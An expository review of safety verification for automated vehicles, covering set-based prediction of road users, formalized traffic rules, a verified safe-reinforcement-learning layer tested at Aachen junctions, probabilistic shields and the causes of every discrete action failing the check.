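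Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* compares the braking assumption with set-based prediction in a highway example. Both were adequate at a horizon of 0.4 seconds. At 1 second, another car had changed lanes, which the braking assumption missed, but the set-based prediction contained the car's actual position. The lane change was legal because the car had kept a safe distance from the ego vehicle, so a guarantee of legal safety has to cover it.

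Under the circle formula, the distance a car could move sideways grows quickly with the horizon. Wang and Althoff allow accelerations of up to 11.5 m/s², which could move a car at most about 0.9 metres sideways in 0.4 seconds. In 1 second, the limit is 5.75 metres, more than the width of a lane.

### What the guarantee rests on

The prediction supports legal safety. Other definitions of safety are weaker. Koschi describes passive safety, which requires only that the ego vehicle be stationary when a collision happens. That can work for slow mobile robots, but a car on a road could satisfy it by stopping so abruptly that the driver behind could not avoid hitting it.

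Even legal safety depends on the limits assumed in the model. By default, Koschi and Althoff's 2020 version limits cars to an acceleration of 8 m/s², cyclists to 3.5 m/s² and a speed of 12 m/s, and pedestrians to 1 m/s² and 2 m/s. If a real road user can exceed one of these limits, the predicted region may be too small.

Conformance testing compares predictions with recorded behaviour to find such cases. In earlier tests that Koschi and Althoff cite, the predicted regions contained the actual paths of all 1,074 vehicles and all 400 pedestrians. This is good evidence, but it cannot establish a hard bound. If the vehicles were a random sample, no failures among 1,074 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 0.3%.

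Their road tests had more mixed results. On 13 March 2019 they drove a BMW 7 series four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, predicting road users' movements throughout. The software had to raise its acceleration limit for only 0.03% of motor vehicles, but for 6.9% of pedestrians. It raised its limit on pedestrian speed in 5.8% of cases. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of all kinds to noisy measurements or gaps in the car's model of its surroundings, and consider the default values reasonable because the revised values were on average only slightly higher. That description fits motor vehicles better than pedestrians. Where the software changed the acceleration limit, it rose from 8 to an average of 9.5 m/s² for motor vehicles and from 1 to an average of 2.2 m/s² for pedestrians. Both averages include a margin of 0.5 m/s² that the software adds to each new value.

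To allow for measurement error, SPOT accepts a range for each road user's position, speed, heading and size instead of a single measurement. The guarantee holds only if the true values lie within those ranges, and wider ranges enlarge the predicted region. If a car's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s either way, the region extends by up to another 1.5 metres in each direction after 3 seconds. Ranges don't account for road users that the sensors miss altogether, so Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the automated car is guaranteed to detect everyone.

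Outside that area, their software assumes that somebody may be there. Wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the field of view, it places an imaginary road user, called a phantom. A phantom car coming from a side road may have any speed from zero to the highest the prediction allows. A phantom in the ego vehicle's own lane is stationary, because a stopped car just out of sight is the worst case there. The software then predicts phantoms as it does visible road users, and can drop any whose threat another phantom already covers.

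In a simulated junction where the ego vehicle could see at most 33 metres, the software created three phantom cars, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. A phantom car 33 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h could arrive in 2 seconds, so poor visibility forces the ego vehicle to slow down. The Munich drives tested this less fully because the software used a fixed rectangular field of view, 100 by 60 metres, and did not account for what parked cars or buildings hid within it.

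Pedestrians need a separate model, since they can turn on the spot and don't follow lanes. The software predicts where they could go using only limits on their acceleration, their speed and where they may walk. In a car park test with a BMW 5 series, Koschi and Althoff raised the acceleration limit to 2 m/s². With that limit, a person standing still could move up to 2.2 metres in 1.6 seconds. The car stopped for a pedestrian blocking its path and drove on once the person had walked away.

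Under the same model, anyone on the pavement could step into the road at any moment. The prediction can instead assume that pedestrians give way to cars, but many don't. In *Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2018) developed a prediction method specifically for pedestrians. The 2020 software can use it to include people who step out and cross the road more or less directly.

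IEEE has tried to make such assumptions depend less on each developer. Its *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a standard with a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in common driving scenarios. Like the limits in SPOT, these assumptions concern how road users move. In 2024 IEEE added guidelines for applying the standard, and in 2025 it added an amendment.

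### Learning the limits from data

Researchers are also trying to derive the model from measurements instead of choosing it by hand. In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) start with recorded data from a system whose equations are unknown. Given a bound on the noise, they compute the set of all models that could have produced the data, then a region containing every state the system could reach next under any of those models. New data can shrink this region by ruling out some of the models. The hard guarantee still holds if the noise bound is right and the method covers that type of system. Their examples are linear and polynomial systems, not traffic. To apply the method to a human driver, someone would still have to set limits on what the driver might choose to do.

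Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, make fewer assumptions but get a weaker guarantee. They train a neural network to predict the next state and measure its errors on data held back from training. With 99 errors and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the basic version of their method uses the 95th smallest error as a safety margin. A new prediction then falls within the margin with at least 95% probability, as long as the new case resembles the old ones. Reachability analysis carries these margins forward over several steps. They tested the method on tasks including lane following. Because it gives only a probability of staying safe, it could not replace SPOT in a safety layer with a hard guarantee.

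### When someone breaks an assumed rule

The software checks its assumptions in every planning cycle. If a road user violates one, the software relaxes or drops that assumption for that road user alone. For example, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, the default prediction allows for speeds up to 60 km/h. If a car is driving at 70 km/h there, the software divides 70 by 50, adds a margin of 0.1 and multiplies the limit by the result, 1.5, to allow for speeds up to 75 km/h. If it detects a car reversing, it adds reversing to that car's prediction. If a car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, the software stops assuming that the car will keep to lanes in its own direction. If a road user leaves the road, the software keeps little more than the limits on acceleration and speed.

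Each change enlarges the region and leaves the ego vehicle less room. The approach works well for violations that begin early and continue, such as speeding, but less well for a driver who runs a red light without warning, because the software can drop the assumption only after the car has crossed the line. By then the ego vehicle may have no safe plan left and may need an emergency response that only reduces the harm.

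### Right of way at intersections

At an intersection, the prediction depends heavily on who has to give way. Suppose the ego vehicle is going straight and an oncoming car may turn left across its lane. The conflict zone is the part of the road that both could use. If the oncoming car is 15 metres from the zone and travelling at 50 km/h, its predicted region reaches the zone within 1 second. Unless the prediction includes right-of-way rules, the safety layer has to treat the zone as occupied, even though the other driver is legally required to wait.

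Koschi and Althoff computed paths for the ego vehicle from recordings of the Munich drives, because they had no permission to let the software steer on public roads. They found a safe path in all but a few situations. In one failure they show, the software had no information about right of way, so it predicted that an oncoming car might cross the ego vehicle's lane.

Before software can use such rules, someone has to state them precisely. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, do this for German law, covering intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. They argue that traffic rules as written are too ambiguous for a vehicle to apply directly. A much simplified rule might read

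G( yields(c, e) → ¬inZone(c) )

Here G means "at all times", ¬ means "not", c is the other car and e is the ego vehicle. The formula means that whenever c has to give way to e, c is not in the conflict zone. A safety layer that assumes this can remove the zone from c's predicted region for as long as c has to wait. Swapping c and e gives the rule for when the ego vehicle has to wait.

### Does relying on rules shift risk onto rule-breakers?

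The safety layer lets the ego vehicle enter the intersection only because it assumes that the oncoming driver will wait. If that driver turns anyway, the safety proof no longer applies. The people most at risk when such assumptions fail are those who break traffic rules and those near them, including children who run into the road.

Critics raised this objection to the best-known test of the approach. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2020. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from their university, TUM, the software predicts all lawful movements by other road users three to six seconds ahead. It lets the car follow a path only if it foresees no collisions and has also found an emergency manoeuvre. The team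 tested it in simulations based on data recorded on drives in Munich. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies, with no loss of driving performance.

Outside experts were more cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, argued that a system based on how people actually behave might avoid collisions that this one would not. Chrisley said a victim's family would take little comfort in knowing that the car had not strictly caused the crash. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, added that the checker and the planner would probably share sensors, so one wrong measurement could cause errors in both.

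Koschi and Althoff's main reply to such objections is that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. This is partly convincing, since a designer can still add protection against rule-breakers. The harder problem is that each violation the prediction allows for enlarges the predicted region. If the safety layer assumed that any oncoming driver might ignore right of way, the ego vehicle would be back to waiting at the intersection.

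Some researchers find the predictions too cautious even with the rules included. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) criticises worst-case methods for leaving the planner too little room. The 2020 study combined the safety software with three driving systems in two traffic scenes. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, agreed that the software kept the car safe under its assumptions, but said that it led to low speeds and stop-go driving. McDermid noted that in one of the published examples the car would have spent more than half its time on a fail-safe path.

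## Verifying actions at an urban intersection

A safety layer can check a whole set of actions at a junction if it can predict other cars' movements and recognise safe final states. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff describe such a layer in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* and test it on recorded traffic. Several earlier examples came from this 2022 Aachen study.

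Its guarantee is unusually strong for intersections. Wang and Althoff compiled a table of reinforcement learning studies for driving, eleven of which covered intersections. The Aachen study was the only one of the eleven with a safety guarantee for unlimited time. One other guaranteed safety for a limited time, three guaranteed it with a certain probability, one guaranteed it for a simplified model of the car, and five gave no guarantee. (Althoff co-wrote both papers.)

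### Narrowing the menu

The menu has 63 regular actions (3 lane choices × 3 directions × 7 accelerations) and a 64th, the fail-safe action. This is a manoeuvre that the layer verified at the previous decision and kept ready.

The layer first removes actions that make no sense in the current situation, because generating and checking a trajectory for each one takes time. It keeps a regular action only if the target lane exists and traffic rules permit the action's direction at the junction. On a road with one lane each way, the only lane choice left is "stay in lane", which gives 1 × 3 × 7 = 21 actions at a four-way junction and 14 at a T-junction with two permitted directions. During a lane change, the agent gets no new choice, and the car completes the change unless a check finds that it has become unsafe.

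For each remaining action, a trajectory planner calculates the ego vehicle's movement over the next 0.4 seconds. The layer then extends this movement with each of two fail-safe manoeuvres: full braking to a standstill, and full acceleration out of the junction followed by braking. This gives two complete plans per action, or 42 for the 21 actions above. The layer repeats the process shortly before the current 0.4 seconds end, when a lane change ends, or when the roads available to the ego vehicle change.

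### The lane check

The first check covers cars travelling in the same lane as the ego vehicle. If the action stays in the current lane, every state in the plan must lie in the invariably safe braking set, meaning that the ego vehicle respects the speed limit and could always stop behind the car in front. If the action changes lane, the plan must also meet this requirement in the target lane.

The check covers the whole plan, including the fail-safe part, so an action can fail even if the 0.4 seconds it lasts are harmless. Accelerating at 4 m/s² for that long adds only 1.6 m/s to the car's speed, but the extra speed may leave too little room to stop.

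### The intersection check

The second check covers cars whose paths cross the ego vehicle's. It considers every vehicle within 50 metres and has three steps:

1. The layer lists all the lanes that the other vehicle could take. Where one of them overlaps the ego vehicle's intended lane, the overlap is a conflict zone.
2. Using SPOT's set-based prediction, it finds the first time at which the other vehicle could reach the zone. It moves back one time step of 0.04 seconds and calls the result t_cz.
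3. It treats the zone as occupied from t_cz onwards.

If the zone runs from s₁ to s₂ metres along the ego vehicle's lane, the blocked combinations of position s and time t are

CO = { (s, t) : t ≥ t_cz and s₁ ≤ s ≤ s₂ }

The layer adds up these blocked regions for all the other vehicles. A plan passes if it never enters any of them.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s, with its front bumper 7 metres from a conflict zone 3.5 metres long. The vehicle is 4.5 metres long, so it has to travel 15 metres for its rear bumper to clear the zone. The table shows what happens if it applies each acceleration for 0.4 seconds and then either brakes at 8 m/s² or accelerates at 8 m/s² up to a limit of 50 km/h.

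| Acceleration chosen | Stops after, if it then brakes | Clears the zone after, if it then accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| +4 m/s² | 9.3 m | 1.3 s |
| +2 m/s² | 8.2 m | 1.4 s |
| +1 m/s² | 7.7 m | 1.4 s |
| 0 m/s² | 7.2 m | 1.4 s |
| −1 m/s² | 6.7 m | 1.4 s |
| −2 m/s² | 6.3 m | 1.5 s |
| −4 m/s² | 5.4 m | 1.5 s |

Suppose another car is 20 metres from the zone and travelling at 50 km/h. If it accelerates as hard as the prediction allows, up to 60 km/h, it arrives after 1.2 seconds. The ego vehicle can't clear the zone by then under any of the accelerating plans. The three braking actions still pass because it can stop within 7 metres, but holding its speed fails by 20 centimetres.

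If the other car is 30 metres away, it needs at least 1.8 seconds, and all seven accelerations pass. The agent may then go first or slow down, and its training determines which it chooses.

### Combining the checks

An action is verified safe only if it passes both checks:

A_safe = A_lane ∩ A_intersection

Both sets contain pairs of an action and one of the two fail-safe manoeuvres. The layer therefore accepts an action only if it passes both checks with the same manoeuvre. If an action passes the lane check only by braking and the intersection check only by accelerating, the layer rejects it because the car cannot do both.

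The agent receives the result as an action mask, a list of 64 entries marking which actions are available. Its neural network assigns a probability to every entry. Masking sets the probabilities of the unavailable entries to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. If three actions had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removed the first, the other two would become 0.6 and 0.4.

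The fail-safe action is always available. If no regular action passes verification, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to its previous action, and the agent receives a penalty of 10. The reward for reaching the goal is 50, so five such penalties cancel it out.

### Why the check is cautious

The blocked region lasts from its start time to the end of the plan. A driver waiting for a car to cross knows roughly when it will be gone and can start moving as it leaves. In the example, the car 20 metres away would clear the zone after 2 seconds at a steady 50 km/h, but the safety layer still treats the zone as occupied and rejects a plan that enters it after 3 seconds.

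An end time would be hard to justify from the prediction alone, because the predicted region includes cases where the other car brakes and enters the zone much later, or stops inside it. Setting a time by which the zone will be clear would require a further assumption, such as a rule that drivers do not stop within a junction.

The layer repeats the check at every decision, so the zone reopens once the other car has driven through and can no longer reach it. Until then, the ego vehicle must have a plan that either clears the zone before the other car's earliest possible arrival or stops short of the zone. It cannot time its approach to pass just behind the other car if it could then no longer stop before the zone.

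This becomes a bigger problem when another car is waiting. Suppose the ego vehicle is stationary 2 metres from the zone, and the other car is stationary 5 metres from the zone. Accelerating at 8 m/s², the other car could reach the zone in 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle needs about 1.8 seconds to get through, even if it uses the strongest acceleration in its action set and then the accelerating fail-safe manoeuvre. The zone therefore stays closed to the ego vehicle for as long as the other car waits, even if the other driver is waiting for the ego vehicle to go.

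The layer also considers every lane the other car could take, whatever its driver intends, so it treats the lane straight ahead as blocked even if the driver is about to turn right. It does not use right of way, traffic signs or traffic lights, so a car that has to give way counts the same as one with priority. The benefit is that the check doesn't depend on other drivers cooperating with the ego vehicle.

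### The Aachen experiment

Krasowski and colleagues tested the layer on inD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at German junctions. They used the four-way junctions at Bendplatz and Frankenburg in Aachen, and a T-junction at Heckstraße. For each scenario, they removed one vehicle from a recording, put the ego vehicle in its place and set the removed vehicle's final position as the goal. A human driver had therefore completed each journey. The other cars repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the ego vehicle.

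This produced 4,829 scenarios (1,966 at Bendplatz, 1,904 at Frankenburg and 959 at Heckstraße). The researchers used 70% of them for training and 30% for testing. They trained separate agents for each junction, running each agent for 500,000 steps. Training an agent with the full safety layer took about 24 hours on one processor thread.

They compared four agents. The baseline agent had no safety checks, but its action set also excluded meaningless actions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the checks. Another agent had only the lane check, and a third had only the intersection check. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached the goal, then the share in which it caused a collision.

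| Junction | Baseline | Lane check only | Intersection check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% / 4.1% | 75.8% / 1.9% | 43.3% / 4.5% | 29.9% / 0.0% |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% / 7.2% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 25.3% / 0.0% |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% / 1.4% | 71.2% / 2.4% | 51.7% / 2.4% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

The agent with both checks caused no collisions in the training scenarios or in roughly 1,450 test scenarios. A sample of that size could not by itself rule out a collision rate of 0.2%. The guarantee comes from the proof, and the experiment is better seen as a test of whether the software implements it correctly.

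The safe agent reached the goal much less often than the baseline agent, and in fewer than a third of the scenarios at every junction. It reached the goal 38% as often as the baseline agent at Heckstraße and 57% as often at Frankenburg, where it came closest to the baseline.

The intersection check causes most of the drop in how often the agent reaches the goal. On its own, it lowered that rate by 14 to 23 percentage points. The lane check alone raised the rate by about 10 points at Bendplatz and Frankenburg and reduced collisions there. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from.

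At Heckstraße, the agent with only the lane check did slightly worse than the baseline on the test scenarios, with a collision rate of 2.4% compared with 1.4%, and fewer arrivals. The test set there had only about 288 scenarios, so those rates correspond to about seven collisions and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the training scenarios, the lane check raised the share of arrivals at all three junctions.

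Although the lane check was harmless by itself, adding it to the intersection check led to a further drop of 5 to 23 points. One likely reason is that a single plan must pass both checks. A plan to accelerate out of the junction may pass the intersection check but fail the lane check if there is a car ahead on the far side.

Neither check was enough alone, because the lane check does not cover crossing traffic and the intersection check does not stop the ego vehicle from hitting a car in front. With only the intersection check, the agent collided slightly more often than the baseline at two of the three junctions.

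### What the experiment left out

The recordings contained pedestrians and cyclists, but the researchers removed them. They say the layer would have to account for both before anyone could use it on a real road. The software also had the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view.

The evaluation excluded scenarios in which the ego vehicle's starting state was not invariably safe. The proof needs this exclusion because its induction has to start from a safe state, but the results therefore do not cover a car put in danger by someone else's mistake. The evaluation also excluded scenarios in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle, after the layer had made its first check. This can happen in real traffic, for example when a car comes out of a driveway.

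The collision figures count only crashes that the ego vehicle caused, in line with legal safety. But a cautious agent brakes where the original driver did not, and recorded cars cannot respond, so the replay cannot show how often real drivers behind it could have stopped.

The researchers excluded a fourth junction, at Neuköllner Strasse, because the agent mostly stopped there with the layer switched on and could not reach its goal. It is a more complex T-junction where traffic depends on signs and lights, which the layer did not take into account. The published rates of reaching the goal therefore cover only the three junctions where the method worked best.

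Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to cautious parameters, which they consider necessary under their current assumptions. They expect adding traffic rules to the check to help at crowded junctions, and report that preliminary experiments with the Neuköllner Strasse data support this. They also suggest a more capable fail-safe planner, having limited theirs to two simple manoeuvres because training requires so many checks.

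### Accepting a small risk instead

Some researchers avoid this caution by giving up the hard guarantee. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, argue that when other road users are very unpredictable, a hard constraint can rule out every action. They allow an action if the probability of reaching the goal without a collision is high enough.

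Their ego vehicle has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it may meet one other car and one pedestrian. It follows a fixed path and chooses among four accelerations, −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s². Before training begins, a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of success for every combination of state and action. This needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. The calculation starts by giving goal states a value of 1 and all other states 0, and then repeats the update

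P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ P(s′, a′)

until the values settle. The sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum means that P(s, a) is the probability of success if the car takes action a now and the safest available action at every later step. Collision states keep a value of 0 because no path leads from them to the goal.

The agent may choose any action with P(s, a) above a threshold λ, which the researchers set at 0.9999. If pulling out now carries a 0.0002 chance of a crash and is otherwise certain to succeed, P(s, a) is 0.9998 and the agent cannot choose it. If no action exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the one with the highest P(s, a), however low.

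The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the results were as follows.

| Policy | Collision rate | Average time steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the threshold | 0.00% | 28.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |

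The agent with the threshold took 28% longer than the ordinary one but was still much faster than the hand-written rules. The random policy also had no collisions, which suggests that the restriction itself prevented them, without the agent having to learn to avoid them. Increasing the ordinary agent's collision penalty was no substitute for the restriction. At the largest penalty tested, the agent stayed where it started.

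In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) extended the method to several road users, noisy sensors and blocked views. The model checker handled the ego vehicle, one car and one pedestrian together, which required about 23 million states. Each further road user would have multiplied that number.

For busier scenes, the software splits the traffic into small groups, each with one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It looks up an action's success probability in every group and uses the lowest. Each scene also includes an imaginary car and pedestrian that might appear from a hidden area. Five neural networks use earlier sensor detections to estimate where hidden road users could be.

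The researchers tested five kinds of scenario, again with 10,000 simulations. None of the policies restricted by the model checker had a collision. In the busiest scenario, with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the restricted agent crossed about as quickly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, while rule-based policies took around twice as long.

### What the probabilistic guarantee lacks

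These results look much better than those from Aachen, but the tests were easier for the safety layer. In both studies, the simulated road users followed the same kind of model that the checker used to calculate probabilities. In the first study, the other driver gave way to pedestrians, followed priority rules and deviated from a standard driver model by at most 1 m/s². The Aachen layer had to allow for any acceleration up to 8 m/s² from every car, and its test traffic came from real drivers.

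The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the transition model, which Bouton and colleagues say must be conservative for the result to hold in the real world. Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, go further and call the need for complete transition probabilities unfeasible in real-world scenarios. They instead use an emergency brake that triggers when the car is almost too close to stop for someone with priority. The brake needs no probabilities, but it is a hand-written rule and does not prove that each action is safe.

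The model checker also works on a grid, with positions 2 metres apart and vehicle speeds 2 m/s apart, and estimates the values in between. Bouton and colleagues note that a stricter threshold can make up for the resulting error. With a threshold of 0.9999, however, an error of 0.0001 is as large as the whole permitted risk.

A less obvious weakness is that the threshold applies to each decision separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual probabilistic shields (safety layers) do not keep the total risk below a set limit. Such a shield can allow two actions that are acceptable individually but exceed the limit together.

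The same can happen with a fixed threshold of 0.9999. Suppose that at every step the agent can take an action with a 0.00009 chance of a crash, after which the safest actions would carry no further risk. The action's value is 0.99991, so it is allowed. But at the next step the agent may choose another equally risky action instead of the safest one. After 28 such steps, about the length of an average crossing, the total risk is 0.25%, 25 times the 0.01% implied by the threshold.

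The simulations did not show anything that bad. But even with no collisions in 10,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, so they cannot confirm a limit of 0.01% either. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might occur in more simulations.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a route leads with equal probability to junction A or junction B. At each one, the agent can either wait safely or make a move that will certainly cause a crash, and the permitted total risk is 50%. An agent that makes the fatal move at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but one that makes it at both exceeds it. When the car arrives at A, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done at B. If it allows the move at both junctions, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the move, it may interfere with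 an agent that was within the limit.

Hard guarantees avoid this dilemma because the permitted risk is zero. An action that could lead to an unavoidable collision is unacceptable whatever the agent would have done elsewhere, so a shield can block every such action without interfering with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues do construct probabilistic shields that keep the total risk within the limit, but these must account for the history of the journey, and learning to make them less restrictive can require a lot of recorded behaviour.

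Splitting a scene into groups creates another gap. Each group's probability is calculated using the best later actions for that group, and different groups may need different ones. Entering the junction might be safe from a car on the left if the ego vehicle then accelerates, and safe from a car on the right if it then brakes. Both probabilities could be close to 1 even though no single plan avoids both cars. The Aachen layer avoids this problem because it checks each complete plan against all the vehicles.

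### Intersection studies from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent work on verified discrete actions is *SanDRA*, although its actions are proposed by a large language model rather than a reinforcement learning agent. The model chooses from 12 combinations, each pairing one of four speed choices (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) with one of three lane choices. It ranks its top three, and the software checks them in order and uses the first one that passes.

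For each combination, the software computes where the ego vehicle could be at each future step if it followed the action and avoided all predicted positions of other cars. If this reachable set becomes empty, the action cannot be carried out safely. A set that stays non-empty suggests but does not prove that the action can be carried out safely, because the software over-approximates the set, which could contain only states that the real car cannot reach. For safety over unlimited time, SanDRA relies on a fail-safe trajectory that it computes in parallel.

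In one example, at a junction with traffic lights, all the actions the language model suggests end up failing verification. The ego vehicle is approaching at 7.7 m/s, and the user has asked it to drive faster. The first two suggestions, moving into the right lane while accelerating or while keeping speed, fail because of the car ahead. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passes even with set-based prediction, but fails once the software adds three German traffic rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. The ego vehicle is going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it switches to the fail-safe trajectory and stops.

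In 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of SanDRA's three suggestions passed in 99.8% of cases on average, and checking took an average of 0.033 seconds. However, the software knew where the other cars would go because it used their recorded paths, and it left out the traffic rules. This made the test less demanding, so the results don't show how often an action would pass in urban traffic with set-based prediction.

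All the tests in which SanDRA's decisions affected what happened next were on simulated motorways. The car avoided collisions in every run with set-based prediction, but in only 73% to 83% of runs, depending on the traffic, when the check used predictions of the most likely movement and no traffic rules.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a safety layer with a hard guarantee for a simpler junction, where the ego vehicle meets one other car and there are no signs or lights. It models the encounter as a game in which the other car may brake or accelerate in any way, and the ego vehicle may observe these actions after a delay. The layer prevented collisions in every scenario tested in the CARLA simulator, but had to intervene earlier when delays were longer. The Aachen study did not address delayed observations, but it handled many more vehicles.

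Two studies from 2026 offer weaker guarantees. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* adds a filter with a probabilistic guarantee to a learned controller at a four-way crossing without traffic lights. The controller alone had collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 of 100 with four, and 15 of 100 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

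*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the cyclists and pedestrians that the Aachen study left out. Its agent learns to keep several measures of collision risk below set limits, giving more weight to the most urgent one, such as the risk from a cyclist cutting in ahead or a car following too closely. It collided less often than earlier methods in simulation. But the limits apply to averages and influence only the training. Once the car is driving, nothing checks its actions before it carries them out.

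## Why every discrete action can fail the check

The Aachen safety layer has a 64th, fail-safe action because all 63 regular actions can fail verification at the same moment. This can happen even when the car is not in danger, because the action set may lack the right action or the prediction may be too conservative. It can also happen because another road user has broken an assumed rule or because a collision is unavoidable. Each cause calls for a different response, but the safety layer can detect only some of these causes while driving.

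### A menu without enough braking

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s, 11.5 metres from a conflict zone. In the settings used by Krasowski and colleagues at Aachen, each regular action lasts 0.4 seconds, regular braking is at most 4 m/s², and the fail-safe manoeuvre that follows brakes at 8 m/s². Another car is too close for the ego vehicle to get through the zone first, so an action passes only if the ego vehicle can still stop before the zone.

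With acceleration a, the ego vehicle covers 4 + 0.08a metres during the action. Its speed is then 10 + 0.4a, and it needs another (10 + 0.4a)²/16 metres to stop. The total distance is

d(a) = 10.25 + 0.58a + 0.01a²

| Acceleration for 0.4 s | Distance needed to stop | With 11.5 m left | With 7.5 m left |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 m/s² | 12.73 m | fails | fails |
| +2 m/s² | 11.45 m | passes | fails |
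| +1 m/s² | 10.84 m | passes | fails |
| 0 m/s² | 10.25 m | passes | fails |
| −1 m/s² | 9.68 m | passes | fails |
| −2 m/s² | 9.13 m | passes | fails |
| −4 m/s² | 8.09 m | passes | fails |
| −6 m/s² (not on the menu) | 7.13 m | passes | passes |
| −8 m/s² (not on the menu) | 6.25 m | passes | passes |

Suppose the agent holds its speed, which the layer allows. One decision later it is still travelling at 10 m/s and is 7.5 metres from the zone, which the other car could now reach within 1 second. The ego vehicle could travel less than 13 metres in that time, but it would need 15.5 metres to clear the zone, which is 3.5 metres long, with its full 4.5-metre length. It therefore has to be able to stop before the zone, and even the hardest regular braking action needs 8.09 metres. Every regular action fails, although any acceleration from −8 to about −5.21 m/s² would pass.

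The layer was correct to approve holding speed at the first decision, because the car could still brake at 8 m/s² afterwards. However, the agent's discrete actions only allow braking at up to 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s at that rate takes 12.5 metres, more than the car had at the start. Even if the agent had braked at 4 m/s² from the start, every discrete action would have failed the check after 1.2 seconds, unless the zone had opened by then.

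The stored fail-safe manoeuvre, full braking, remains valid throughout and stops the car 1.25 metres before the zone. After 0.4 seconds of full braking, the car is travelling at 6.8 m/s with 4.14 metres left, and regular braking at 4 m/s² passes the check again with 5 centimetres to spare. The set of safe discrete actions can therefore be empty for as little as one decision.

### Four causes and the response to each

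In this example, the set of discrete actions is too coarse. The layer could verify other actions as safe, but the agent cannot propose them. Designers can prevent this by adding actions or by letting the agent choose from a continuous range. If it happens on the road, the car has to use the stored manoeuvre.

In the same situation, the prediction may also be too cautious. Suppose the other car is 13 metres from the zone, travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver is about to stop at a give-way line. Driving on would be safe, but the Aachen layer ignores right of way, so it allows for this car reaching the zone in 0.94 seconds and rejects every regular action. Adding harder braking to the available actions would also have prevented the failure, so an overly cautious prediction and a limited set of actions can both contribute to the same failure.

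The lasting remedy for excessive caution is a more precise model, for example one with more traffic rules or narrower measurement ranges. Krasowski warns that without a tight safety specification, the layer may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection. However, a designer cannot simply lower the assumed limits on other cars until more actions pass, because the prediction could then miss what those cars actually do. The car also should not relax its model while driving just because no action passes.

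Third, another road user may have broken an assumed rule. For example, a car travelling at 5 m/s might cut in from the next lane 4 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. If it then brakes fully, it will stop after 1.6 metres, leaving the ego vehicle 5.6 metres to stop when it needs 6.25. No braking action can pass the check, whether or not it is in the discrete action set. The stored manoeuvre also fails, because the layer verified it on the assumption that nobody would merge so closely.

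A crash is still far from certain. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can slow to 5 m/s while closing the gap by only 1.6 metres. The right response is to update the prediction for that car and restore a safe distance quickly. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) presents a motorway safety layer that does this by relaxing its constraints when an illegal manoeuvre makes them impossible to satisfy. Krasowski and colleagues say their fail-safe planner favours comfort and cannot react as sharply as such cases require.

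Now suppose the other car cuts in only 1 metre ahead, holds its speed, and leaves no room to steer around it. The collision is unavoidable, but full braking reduces the impact speed from 5 to 3 m/s. A check that only passes or fails actions can't identify the least harmful one, because it rejects them all. The automated car therefore needs an emergency planner that limits the harm.

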